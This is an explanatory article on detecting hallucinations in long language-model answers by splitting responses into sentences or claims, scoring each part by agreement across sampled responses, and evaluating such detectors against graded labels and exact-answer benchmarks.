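# Flagging hallucinations in long language-model answers: splitting a response, scoring its parts and combining the scores

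## What is the three-stage pipeline, and why is it needed?

Large language models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. A *hallucination* is a statement in a model's output that is false or unsupported but reads as fact, such as a wrong birth year in a biography or a prize that was never awarded. Hallucination detection is the attempt to find such statements automatically. A suitable reference work for checking them does not always exist, so researchers have built detectors that need only the model itself. These detectors give the model the same prompt several more times, split the first answer into small parts, and score each part by how well the other answers agree with it.

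Leading models still guess when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a common explanation that models guess because training rewards a fluent answer more than a well-judged refusal.

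According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the test behind these figures has 3,000 separate questions. Each answer gets one verdict, which does not suit long answers.

### Why one score is not enough

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people break biographies by ChatGPT into short statements of one fact each and check every statement against Wikipedia. An average biography had about eight sentences and 35 statements, and 58% of the statements passed. About 40% of the sentences contained both true and false statements. Later models do better but still mix true and false claims. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, repeated the biography task with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found between 65% and 79% of the claims correct.

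A yes-or-no verdict on a long answer doesn't show how much of it is supported. Min and colleagues illustrate this with two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. If every fact must be supported, both score zero. Nearly every long answer fails this test, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

A graded score for the whole text avoids this problem but still doesn't show where the errors are. A confidence of 0.6 could describe a biography with one invented paragraph or one with small errors throughout, and a reader would handle the two differently. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024) say they score each claim separately because users need to know which statements in a paragraph they can rely on. Errors were also unevenly spread in the biographies that Min and colleagues checked,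 where facts near the end were markedly less accurate than facts near the beginning.

A good whole-answer score is also hard to produce. Detectors for short answers typically measure how similar complete answers are to each other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, found that this stops working as answers get longer, because all pairs of long answers to the same question look alike. Two biographies of the same person, for example, share a structure and most of their vocabulary, so a different year of death barely changes the similarity.

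This last objection is a matter of degree. Bouchard and colleagues tested BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches words by their meaning in context, on complete biographies. Its scores correlated with the answers' measured accuracy at 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model (1 is a perfect straight-line relation, 0 is none). Averaging the scores of single claims, with the simplest claim-level method, gave 0.56 to 0.73. This raised the correlation by 0.12 to 0.15 for three of the models, but by only 0.01 for the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The stronger argument for splitting is that a whole-answer score, however good, can't be used to tell which sentence is wrong.

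### What repeated sampling can reveal

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program then picks one. If the program always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gives the same or nearly the same answer every time. If it instead picks at random according to the probabilities, which is called *sampling*, the answers differ from run to run.

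A setting called *temperature* controls how much the answers vary. The model gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two candidates have raw scores of 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as probable as the second at $T=1$ and about 7.4 times as probable at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring candidate approaches 1, and "temperature 0" means always choosing it. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) generated the answer to be checked at temperature 0 and then drew 20 more at temperature 1. The answer being checked is the *original response*, and the $m$ further answers are the *sampled responses*.

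Manakul and colleagues also stated the assumption behind the whole approach, which is that a model's sampled responses will tend to contain the same facts if it knows about a subject, and will tend to diverge and contradict each other if it makes facts up. "Knows" is shorthand for how training shapes the model's next-token probabilities. The training text contains a great deal about Lionel Messi, so after the words "Lionel Messi is a" the token "footballer" takes most of the probability, and nearly every sample will contain it. After "John Smith is a" the probability is likely to spread over many professions, and each sample may contain a different one.

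In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked about Ramesses IV repeatedly called him the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty of Egypt but gave different dates for his reign from one sample to the next. The agreement supports the statement about the dynasty, while the disagreement casts doubt on the dates in the same answer.

True statements tend to recur across samples and false ones tend to vary, but there are exceptions. A true but minor detail may appear in only a few samples because a short biography can't include everything, and a false statement may appear in all of them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore claim only to detect *confabulations*, statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked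 about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method isn't meant to detect errors that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

### Black-box access and the entailment model

Sampling has the practical advantage of requiring only *black-box access*, meaning that the user can send prompts and read the replies. Grey-box methods also need the model's token probabilities, and white-box methods need its internal activations. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet often withhold both. Farquhar and colleagues could not obtain token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time of their experiments, although OpenAI later made them available. Open models do not always solve the problem, since the service that runs the model may not pass the probabilities on, as Bouchard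 and colleagues found with Llama 4. Black-box methods do require extra computation. CVS Health's *Long-Text Scorers*, the documentation of a software package that implements them, lists the need for several generations per prompt and the added delay as drawbacks.

After sampling, a program has to decide whether the samples agree with a given statement. Most of the methods use an *entailment model* for this rather than matching words, because different wordings can mean the same thing, such as "she was born in Graz" and "a native of Graz". An entailment model is a classifier, usually far smaller than the language model under test. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The three probabilities add up to 1. The task is also called natural language inference (NLI).

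Suppose the premise is "Malin was born in Graz and became a cartographer." The hypothesis "Malin was a cartographer" should get a high probability of entailment, and "Malin was born in Linz" a high probability of contradiction. "Malin won a medal" should come out as neutral, because the premise doesn't mention medals. The order of the two texts matters because a long biography can entail a short statement but is almost never entailed by one. So the sampled response is normally the premise, and the statement being checked is the hypothesis.

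An entailment probability is one example of a *consistency function*, which a scorer uses to measure agreement between two texts. Bouchard and colleagues write it as $\eta(a,b)$, with values from 0 to 1. Another example is embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close the lists are. A large language model can also judge whether a passage supports a statement, which is the method Jiang and colleagues used.

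### The three stages

Bouchard and colleagues describe the detectors as a pipeline of three functions. Here $y_0$ is the original response and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the sampled responses.

The pipeline starts with *decomposition*, which splits a response into *units*. A unit is either a sentence or a *claim*, a short self-contained statement of a single fact that a language model extracts from the response. In symbols,

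$$\delta_g : \mathcal{Y} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{S}_g),$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible responses, $g$ is the chosen size of unit (sentence or claim), and $\mathcal{S}_g$ is the set of all possible units of that size. The letter $\mathcal{P}$ indicates that the function returns a set of units and not just one. Ordinary software can find the sentences. Claims require a language model, though not necessarily the one that wrote the answer.

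Next, a unit scorer gives each unit a number from 0 to 1:

$$c_g : \mathcal{S}_g \times \mathcal{E} \to [0,1].$$

A higher *unit score* means that the unit is more likely to be correct. The methods differ most in the evidence $\mathcal{E}$ that the scorer uses. This may be the original sampled responses, the sampled responses after decomposition, or new answers to a question about the unit. A user who wants warnings sets a threshold $\tau_g$, and the detector flags every unit that scores below it.

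Finally, *aggregation* combines the unit scores into one confidence for the response:

$$A : [0,1]^* \to [0,1].$$

The star means that $A$ accepts a list of any finite length, which is necessary because one answer may yield six claims and another sixty. The simplest choice for $A$ is the average. The response-level confidence can have its own threshold, $\tau_y$, below which the detector flags the whole answer.

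The stages are largely interchangeable. For instance, the definition of $A$ does not depend on how the unit scores were computed. But some combinations do not work. Graph-based scoring, which pools the claims from all the responses and removes duplicates, has no sentence version, because sentences usually contain several facts and rarely duplicate one another exactly. *Uncertainty-aware decoding* also requires claims. It deletes those whose scores fall below a threshold and has a language model rewrite the answer from the rest.

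### An invented biography

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Teodora Malin, a person invented for this example, and the model replies: "Teodora Malin was an Austrian cartographer. She was born in Graz in 1911 and trained in Vienna. Her maps of the Julian Alps earned her the Herder Medal in 1954." The detector then sends the model the same prompt five more times.

Splitting the response into sentences gives three units, while splitting it into claims gives eight: Malin was Austrian, she was a cartographer, she was born in Graz, she was born in 1911, she trained in Vienna, she mapped the Julian Alps, she received the Herder Medal, and she received it in 1954.

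The five sampled responses all describe an Austrian cartographer from Graz who mapped the Julian Alps. Four place her training in Vienna, and the fifth omits it. They give four different years of birth. One lists a state prize in 1961, another lists an honorary doctorate, and the other three mention no honour. The scorer compares each claim with these texts. Nationality, profession, birthplace and the maps score high, and Vienna scores only a little lower. The year of birth, the medal and the medal's date score low. The scores for the medal and its date depend a good deal on how the scorer treats omissions, because the three samples that mention no honour neither support nor contradict the medal.

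Averaging the scores gives the biography fairly high confidence because most of its claims scored well, while taking the lowest score would give it very low confidence. With a sensible threshold, the detector flags the birth year, the medal and the medal's date, so the user has three claims to check instead of eight. If the units had been sentences, the sound birthplace and the doubtful birth year would have shared one score. The detector did not check the claims against a record of Malin's life, so it would have missed a wrong birthplace that all five samples repeated.

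### Where the methods came from

The elements of the pipeline appeared separately, within about a year and a half. Manakul and colleagues scored the sentences of 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, and averaged the sentence scores into a score for each passage. They tried five ways of measuring agreement, including an entailment model and a prompt to a language model. They also acknowledged that one sentence can mix true and false information, and cited FActScore, by Min and colleagues, which had appeared a few weeks after the first version of their own paper. FActScore grades answers against Wikipedia and is not a sampling detector, but later detectors adopted its smaller unit, the individual claim. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues extended sentence-by-sentence comparison to longer answers from six models. One variant of their method, LUQ ("long-text uncertainty quantification"),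 scores claims, and another looks for the closest matching sentence in each sample. In June 2024 Farquhar and colleagues turned each factual statement into questions, had the model answer them afresh, and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. Jiang and colleagues drew a graph that links every claim to every response that entails it. They noticed that the usual method, counting how many samples support a claim, amounts to counting the claim's links in the graph, and asked whether other properties of the graph would work better.

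These papers used different names, models and units, which made it hard to tell whether a better result came from a better idea or from splitting the answer into smaller pieces. Bouchard and colleagues' 2026 taxonomy sorts the scorers into four families and treats several older methods as special cases, so experimenters can change one stage and hold the others fixed. The table applies its definitions to the earlier work, including two variants of SelfCheckGPT.

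| Work | Unit | What the scorer compares it with | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues, entailment variant | Sentence | Each whole sampled response | Unit-response |
| Manakul and colleagues, BERTScore variant | Sentence | The closest sentence in each sampled response | Matched-unit |
| Zhang and colleagues, LUQ | Sentence | Each whole sampled response | Unit-response |
| Zhang and colleagues, LUQ-atomic | Claim | Each whole sampled response | Unit-response |
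| Zhang and colleagues, LUQ-pair | Sentence | The closest sentence in each sampled response | Matched-unit |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Factoid, which may hold several claims | New answers to questions about it | Unit-question |
| Jiang and colleagues | Claim | A graph of all claims and responses | Graph-based |

### Three measures of a detector

To compare such methods, researchers need units already labeled true or false. They then check how well the scores match those labels, often using one of three measures.

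*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct unit scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose an answer has two true claims, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. The true claim scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. A scorer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

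*AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected units that belong to the class of interest, and recall is the share of that class that is selected. For the same four claims, let the true ones be the class of interest, with claims selected from the highest score down. Precision is 1 out of 1 at the first true claim, which scores 0.9, and 2 out of 3 at the second, which scores 0.6, because the false claim at 0.7 is selected before it. The average of these two precision values, about 0.83, is a standard estimate of the area.

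Chance level for AUPRC is the share of the class of interest, here 0.5, which makes the figures easy to misread. In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of the sentences contained errors, so a random scorer reaches about 0.73 at finding false sentences and 0.27 at finding true ones. Their entailment variant reached 0.93 and 0.66, respectively. The 0.66 is about 0.39 above chance, while the 0.93 is about 0.20 above it.

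*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities, and lower values are better. It sorts the units into bins by score, then averages the gap between each bin's average score and the share of its units that are correct, weighting each bin by the number of units in it. If ten claims score about 0.9 and six of them are true, while ten others score about 0.2 and three are true, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ECE is 0.2.

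A scorer can rank units well and still be badly calibrated, since AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores. Bouchard and colleagues found an extreme case in PageRank, a graph measure developed to rank web pages. On Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about science and geography, it had the highest AUROC of any claim scorer, 0.67, yet its ECE stayed above 0.6 throughout their experiments. PageRank values add up to 1 across the graph, so in a graph with dozens of claims even the best-supported claim scores close to zero.

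## How are the flags checked against the truth?

All three measures require labeled units, and labeling by hand is slow because 500 short biographies contain more than 10,000 claims. Researchers usually use a second language model to label each unit by comparing it with a reference text. This grader also makes mistakes, which affect every figure for a detector's accuracy.

### The FActScore procedure

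The usual procedure comes from FActScore. A program splits the answer into units. For each unit, a language model receives the unit together with the Wikipedia article on the same subject and answers yes or no to the question of whether the article supports it. The answer's score is the share of units that get a yes. With $\delta_g(y)$ for the units of answer $y$ and $W$ for the article,

$$F(y) = \frac{1}{|\delta_g(y)|}\sum_{s \in \delta_g(y)} \mathbb{1}[W \text{ supports } s],$$

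where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 20 of 25 claims pass, the score is 0.8. A two-claim biography in which both claims pass gets a perfect 1, however much it leaves out.

Studies of detectors use the yes-or-no labels to test whether unit scores separate good units from bad ones, and $F(y)$ to test whether the response-level confidence follows the accuracy of whole answers.

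"Incorrect" here means "not supported by the article". Under Bouchard and colleagues' grading instructions, the grader answers no if the claim contradicts the article, contains information that the article lacks, or goes further than the article does. The grader must not use outside knowledge or make inferences, but it may accept a paraphrase. Suppose the Wikipedia article on Teodora Malin, the invented cartographer, gave her birthplace but not her education. The claim that she trained in Vienna would count as an error even if it were true. A detector that gave the claim a high score because every sampled response repeated it would be penalized.

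A sentence fails if any part of it lacks support, so a smaller share of sentences than of claims passes. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues graded, 35% to 53% of sentences passed, depending on the model. The share of claims that passed was 26 to 30 percentage points higher.

### The 2026 comparative study

Bouchard and colleagues used these labels to compare scorers from all four families on the same answers. They took the biography prompts from FActScore and built the science and geography set, FactScore-STEM-Geo, themselves.

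| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Biography prompts | 500, each asking for a biography of a named person |
| Science and geography prompts | 400, with 100 each on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body, and mountains |
| Models tested | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Answers per prompt | One original response and 10 sampled responses |
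| Average length of an answer | 80 to 156 words, 4 to 6 sentences, 22 to 32 claims |
| Sentence splitting | spaCy, an ordinary text-processing package |
| Claim extraction, merging of duplicate claims, question writing, grading | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Entailment model | DeBERTa-large, trained on the MNLI inference dataset |
| Unit-question scoring | One question per claim or two per sentence, with six answers to each question |

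The evaluation of the claim scorers excluded subjective claims, such as a statement that a mountain is beautiful, because no article can settle them. All sentences were kept, since a single sentence often contains both facts and opinions. Removing the subjective claims left 7,972 biography claims and 9,842 science and geography claims for Llama 4. The average number of claims per answer implies totals of about 10,800 and 10,100 before this step, so the filter seems to have removed about a quarter of the biography claims but only 3% of the others.

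None of the five models is still among the newest, so the accuracy figures apply to an earlier generation, and the scorers might rank differently on newer models. Bouchard and colleagues used one temperature and one entailment model throughout, and acknowledge that other choices could change the results.

Each of the four science and geography categories uses the 100 subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles. A long article gives the grader more to check against, which should reduce the number of true claims that fail only because the article omits them. This selection also favors well-documented subjects, while hallucinations are more likely on obscure ones. The biography prompts were not selected this way.

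### What agreement between graders can show

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers along with those of the other models, so it might have favored its own. To check, Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade claims and sentences from four of the five models, leaving out Llama 4. For each model, they sampled 400 claims and 400 sentences. Gemini had marked half of each sample correct and half incorrect. The two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of the claims and 82% to 85% of the sentences.

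Graders who guessed would also agree fairly often. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Because Gemini had accepted exactly half of each sample, $p_e$ is 0.5 and the formula reduces to $2p_o - 1$, so agreement on 92% of the units gives a kappa of 0.84. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.84 for claims and from 0.63 to 0.70 for sentences. It was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash's own answers as for GPT-4o's, which suggests that Gemini did not favor itself much.

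Most disagreements over sentences were cases where Gemini accepted a sentence and GPT-4o rejected it. For sentences by GPT-4o mini, the published figures imply that GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the ones Gemini accepted but accepted only about 5% of the ones Gemini rejected. The sentence labels are therefore less certain than the claim labels, and part of any scorer's apparent weakness on sentences may come from the labels.

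This check makes it unlikely that the results depend heavily on which of the two models does the grading, but it can't establish that the grades are right. Both graders received the same article and instructions, so both would reject a true claim that the article omits. They may also misread long articles in similar ways. Even a kappa of 1 would not rule out shared mistakes. Human judgments made independently of the graders could expose them, but the check did not include any.

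### Unsupported claims that are true

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones for short answers. They took 300 questions from three widely used question sets and had three small open models answer each one. A human annotator labeled all 900 answers, marking an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail. The annotator could look up details that the reference did not settle. A second person labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.81.

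Seven language models then graded the same answers under different definitions of a hallucination. One prompt defined it as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or does not support. Another counted only contradictions and specific false details, and stated that a true claim missing from the reference answer is not a hallucination.

The "not supported" definition led to many false alarms. The annotator had accepted 147 of the 300 answers by Mistral-7B, and GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these under that definition. Under the narrower definition it flagged 40, and its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa barely changed on the same answers, going from 0.69 to 0.71, so the size of the effect depends on how each model interprets the instructions. An entailment model that used the reference answer as its premise did very badly, with kappas of 0.03 to 0.05,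 because it cannot tell a true addition from a false one.

To test whether true additions caused the false alarms, Valjakka and colleagues cut 138 correct answers down to their core. For example, they kept the title of a novel and deleted the description of its plot. GPT-5-mini, again using the "not supported" definition, flagged 53% of the full answers and 23% of the shortened ones.

The grading instructions used by Bouchard and colleagues apply the same rule to long answers. The harm is probably smaller there, because a full Wikipedia article leaves out far less than a reference answer of a few words, but Bouchard and colleagues did not measure it. Valjakka and colleagues accept that lack of support can be the right test for some tasks, such as summarizing a document, but they object to using it when the aim is to find false statements.

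They also found that graders became less reliable as answers got longer, although no answer exceeded 128 tokens. The three best graders disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Grading single claims may avoid some of this drop in reliability, since a grader of whole answers has to find one false detail among many true ones.

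Agreement between models can be a misleading sign of accuracy. In the same data, the commercial models that followed the factual-correctness prompts agreed with one another at kappas of 0.72 to 0.88, but their agreement with the annotator, averaged over the three answering models, was only 0.65 to 0.74.

Wrong labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose that a detector has a true AUROC of $A$, and that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the claims labeled incorrect are really true. If these mislabeled claims are typical true claims, the detector can rank them below other true claims only by luck, and the measured AUROC becomes

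$$(1-\varepsilon)A + 0.5\,\varepsilon.$$

With $A = 0.85$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it falls to 0.78. But the mislabeled claims may not be typical. A true detail that Wikipedia omits is probably obscure, so the sampled responses are likely to omit it too. The detector then gives the claim a low score, the grader marks it incorrect, and the true claim counts as a correctly detected error.

### A benchmark with exact answers

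Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoided these problems by doing without a grader. Their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), consists of tasks that have one correct long answer, which a program can work out in advance. In the six main tasks, a model has to:

- multiply two matrices;
- compute their Kronecker product, a larger matrix made by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other;
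- write out the complement of a strand of DNA, replacing A with T, C with G, and the reverse;
- predict the output of a Python function;
- find every truth value that follows from a set of logical formulas;
- list, in order, every word in a text that belongs to a given category, such as colors.

An *atom* is the smallest part of an answer with a meaning of its own, such as one number in a matrix. A *line* is a larger group, such as a row of the matrix. The benchmark has 1,748 prompts and 54,797 atoms. More than half of the atoms come from the DNA task, so Amit and colleagues computed each result separately for every task and then averaged across tasks. An atom is correct only if it exactly matches the atom at the same position in the right answer. This rules out grader errors, but a model that skips one word in a list may get every later position wrong.

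Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used two forms of AUROC. *Pooled* AUROC, which they call macro-AUROC, compares correct and incorrect units across all answers. *Within-answer* AUROC, which they call micro-AUROC, compares only units from the same answer.

The within-answer AUROC and the pooled AUROC can differ widely. Suppose a detector scores ten claims from two biographies. In the biography of a famous footballer, four true claims score 0.95, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.85, and one false claim scores 0.90. In the biography of a little-known chemist, one true claim scores 0.30, and four false claims score 0.35, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.25. Within each biography, the true claim scores higher in two of the four true-false pairs, so the within-answer AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Across both biographies, the true claim scores higher in 20 of 25 pairs,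 so the pooled AUROC is 0.80. Sixteen of those 20 pairs compare a true claim about the footballer with a false one about the chemist. The scores distinguish the well-known subject from the obscure one but don't help find the errors in either biography.

Someone reading a single biography needs scores that rank the claims within that biography well. Bouchard and colleagues pooled all the units from each combination of model and dataset and calculated one AUROC over them. Their best claim-level results, between 0.67 and 0.80, may therefore partly reflect differences between easy and hard subjects.

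On SALT, the within-answer AUROC for single atoms mostly lay between 0.45 and 0.7, so the confidence scores were often little better than chance at locating errors inside an answer. Amit and colleagues found that lines were easier to rank than atoms (paired test across the models, $p = 7.5 \times 10^{-9}$), but they showed this for pooled AUROC, so lines within a single answer may still be hard to rank.

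The study also compared models trained to reason step by step with otherwise matching models that lacked this training, and ordinary models with and without a prompt to think step by step. In relative terms, reasoning raised the share of correct atoms by 78% and reduced calibration error by 61%, but it lowered AUROC by 23%. Reasoning training affected both accuracy and AUROC more than prompting did. The better calibration followed from the higher accuracy, and a statistical analysis found no significant separate contribution from reasoning. A reasoning model may therefore make fewer errors, but its confidence scores may be less useful for finding those that remain.

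Exact labels made it possible to follow errors through an answer. Accuracy was higher near the beginning than near the end, as Min and colleagues found in biographies. When 15% of the earlier atoms were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors caused later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the earlier part of a model's DNA answer and had the model generate a later letter again. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. The accuracy of the whole preceding text mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

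Amit and colleagues tested only confidence scores taken from the model's token probabilities and from *verbalized confidence*, in which the model states how sure it is, so their results do not cover detectors that compare sampled responses. Their tasks are also far from ordinary prose, since copying out a DNA complement requires sustained attention to a rule and no knowledge of people or places. The ranking of the confidence measures on these tasks matched the ranking on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.68 for AUROC on lines), but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

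Bouchard and colleagues' data show no clear sign that reasoning harms sampling detectors in the same way. Their two Gemini models reason by default, and the best claim scorers reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.76 on biographies from those models, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the other three models. But the models are not matched pairs, so the comparison could miss a moderate loss.

### When a high AUPRC means little

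Most of the claims in these datasets are correct, so the chance level of AUPRC is high. On GPT-4o's biographies, the highest AUPRC of any claim scorer was 0.90, only 0.11 above the chance level of 0.79. On GPT-4o mini's biographies, the same scorer reached 0.85, which is 0.20 above the chance level of 0.65. The scorer did better on GPT-4o mini's biographies despite the lower AUPRC, as its AUROC confirms (0.77, compared with 0.72 on GPT-4o's). Even a poor scorer, with an AUROC of only 0.60, had an AUPRC of 0.84 on GPT-4o's biographies.

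Bouchard and colleagues computed AUPRC with correct claims as the positive class. Using false claims instead would show more clearly how well the flags find errors. Random scores would then give an AUPRC of about 0.21 on GPT-4o's biographies. Comparing AUPRC between claims and sentences is also misleading, because chance level depends on the share graded correct, which in those biographies was about 79% for claims but only 53% for sentences.

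## Should a response be split into sentences or claims?

Claims are the better choice when measured by AUROC, which suits this comparison better than AUPRC. Bouchard and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and question set, and in all ten the best claim scorer ranked claims more accurately than the best sentence scorer ranked sentences. Splitting a response more finely also has drawbacks, which this comparison mostly leaves out.

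### Three sizes of unit

A rule-based program splits text into sentences by checking whether each full stop, question mark or exclamation mark ends a sentence. A full stop after "Dr" or inside "3.5" does not, while one followed by a space and a capital letter usually does. Other programs use a small trained model to place the boundaries. Both methods take almost no computation and leave the wording unchanged, but they also keep sentences that state no fact. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to discard these, including opinions, instructions and remarks that only guide the reader.

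Claims require a prompt. Bouchard and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the response with four instructions:

1. Break each sentence into pieces that hold one independent fact each, normally in the form subject, verb, object.
2. Put each piece on a line of its own.
3. Make each piece self-contained, using the original subject and not a pronoun.
4. Where there is no independent fact, write "NONE".

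Worked examples follow the instructions, and the model tends to imitate them.

Farquhar and colleagues used a unit between these two sizes, the *factoid*. They prompted GPT-4 to list every specific factual proposition in a biography as a separate sentence, but did not limit a proposition to one fact or forbid pronouns. The 21 biographies in their dataset yielded 150 factoids, about seven each, or one for every 62 characters (roughly ten words). Bouchard and colleagues' prompt produced about one claim for every four words of a biography.

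The last sentence of the invented biography of Teodora Malin might come out as follows.

| Unit | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Her maps of the Julian Alps earned her the Herder Medal in 1954. |
| Factoids | Teodora Malin made maps of the Julian Alps. <br> Her maps earned her the Herder Medal in 1954. |
| Claims | Teodora Malin mapped the Julian Alps. <br> Teodora Malin received the Herder Medal. <br> Teodora Malin received the Herder Medal in 1954. |

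If only the date is wrong, the whole sentence is wrong, as are one of the two factoids and one of the three claims. The claims locate the error most precisely, but none of them states that Malin received the medal *for the maps*. If she had received it for a textbook, all three claims would still be true even though the sentence would be false.

### Does the extractor do its job?

A language model can make mistakes when it rewrites an answer as claims. To see how often this happens, two of the comparative study's authors read 410 claims that Gemini had extracted from 15 responses, three from the biographies and three from each of the four science and geography categories.

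| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the claim match what the response states? | 409 of 410 |
| Can a reader understand it without the response? | 397 of 410 |
| Did the extractor leave any claims out? | 3 missing |

"Matches" here means faithful to the response, whether or not the response is true. The 13 claims that failed the second test were accurate, but readers would need the surrounding text to understand them, for example to tell whom a pronoun referred to. The check covered only one extractor and 15 responses, and it did not test whether the claims repeated one another.

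Other manual checks also found few serious faults. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with GPT-4's factoids in every case. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, includes a review of 120 randomly chosen segments, 11 of which had faults: five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three segments were not fully split, two claims had unresolved references, and one was uninformative. Correcting these 11 by hand changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

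The wording of the prompt can matter more than these figures suggest. *CREDENCE* (2026) compares several extractors and reports that giving each system its own prompt had created differences of up to 0.14 in a score for matching the intended claims, which came from the prompts rather than the models. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, also warns that claim-level results depend on how the response was split. Two papers that report "claim-level" accuracy may therefore have measured different things.

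### The main comparison

The table gives the highest AUROC that any sampling-based scorer reached in Bouchard and colleagues' experiments.

| Model | Biographies, claims | Biographies, sentences | Science and geography, claims | Science and geography, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
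| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

No sentence scorer exceeded 0.716, and on the science and geography questions several of the sentence figures are not far above chance.

Bouchard and colleagues scored both claims and sentences by the average probability that a sampled response entails the unit. Claims still led by 0.05 to 0.12, so a better choice of scorers does not explain the difference. The lead does not hold for scorers that turn each unit into a question, because a single fact often makes a poor question.

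The lead of claim scorers over sentence scorers may come partly from the test. The sentence labels are less reliable than the claim labels, which pulls the AUROC of sentence scorers towards 0.5. The evaluation also removed subjective statements from the claims but not from the sentences. On SALT, the larger units were easier to rank, though a matrix row is not much like a sentence.

### Why a mixed sentence is hard to score

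A sentence is labeled incorrect if any part of it is unsupported, so a sentence with four true facts and one false one gets the same label as a sentence with five false facts. However, the sampled responses will probably support most of the first sentence and little of the second. A single score can't show both that most of the first sentence is correct and that the sentence as a whole is labeled incorrect.

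True sentences have a related problem. A sampled response entails a sentence only if it entails every part of it, so a response that omits one detail gives the sentence no support. Suppose that each true detail appears in 80% of the samples and each false one in 20%, independently of the others. Of ten samples, about eight will then support a true claim and two will support a false one. For a sentence with five true details, the expected share of supporting samples is

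$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

and for a sentence with four true details and one false one it is

$$0.8^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.08.$$

The difference has shrunk from six samples in ten to about two and a half, so chance variation between samples is more likely to put the two sentences in the wrong order. Length also distorts the ranking, because a true sentence with eight details would get support from 17% of the samples, while a false sentence with only one detail would get support from 20%.

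Real checkers are less strict than this, which leads to the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reviews misclassified claims and reports that the checker repeatedly accepted unsplit, multi-part statements when the evidence supported only some of their parts. A false date in an otherwise correct sentence can pass this way.

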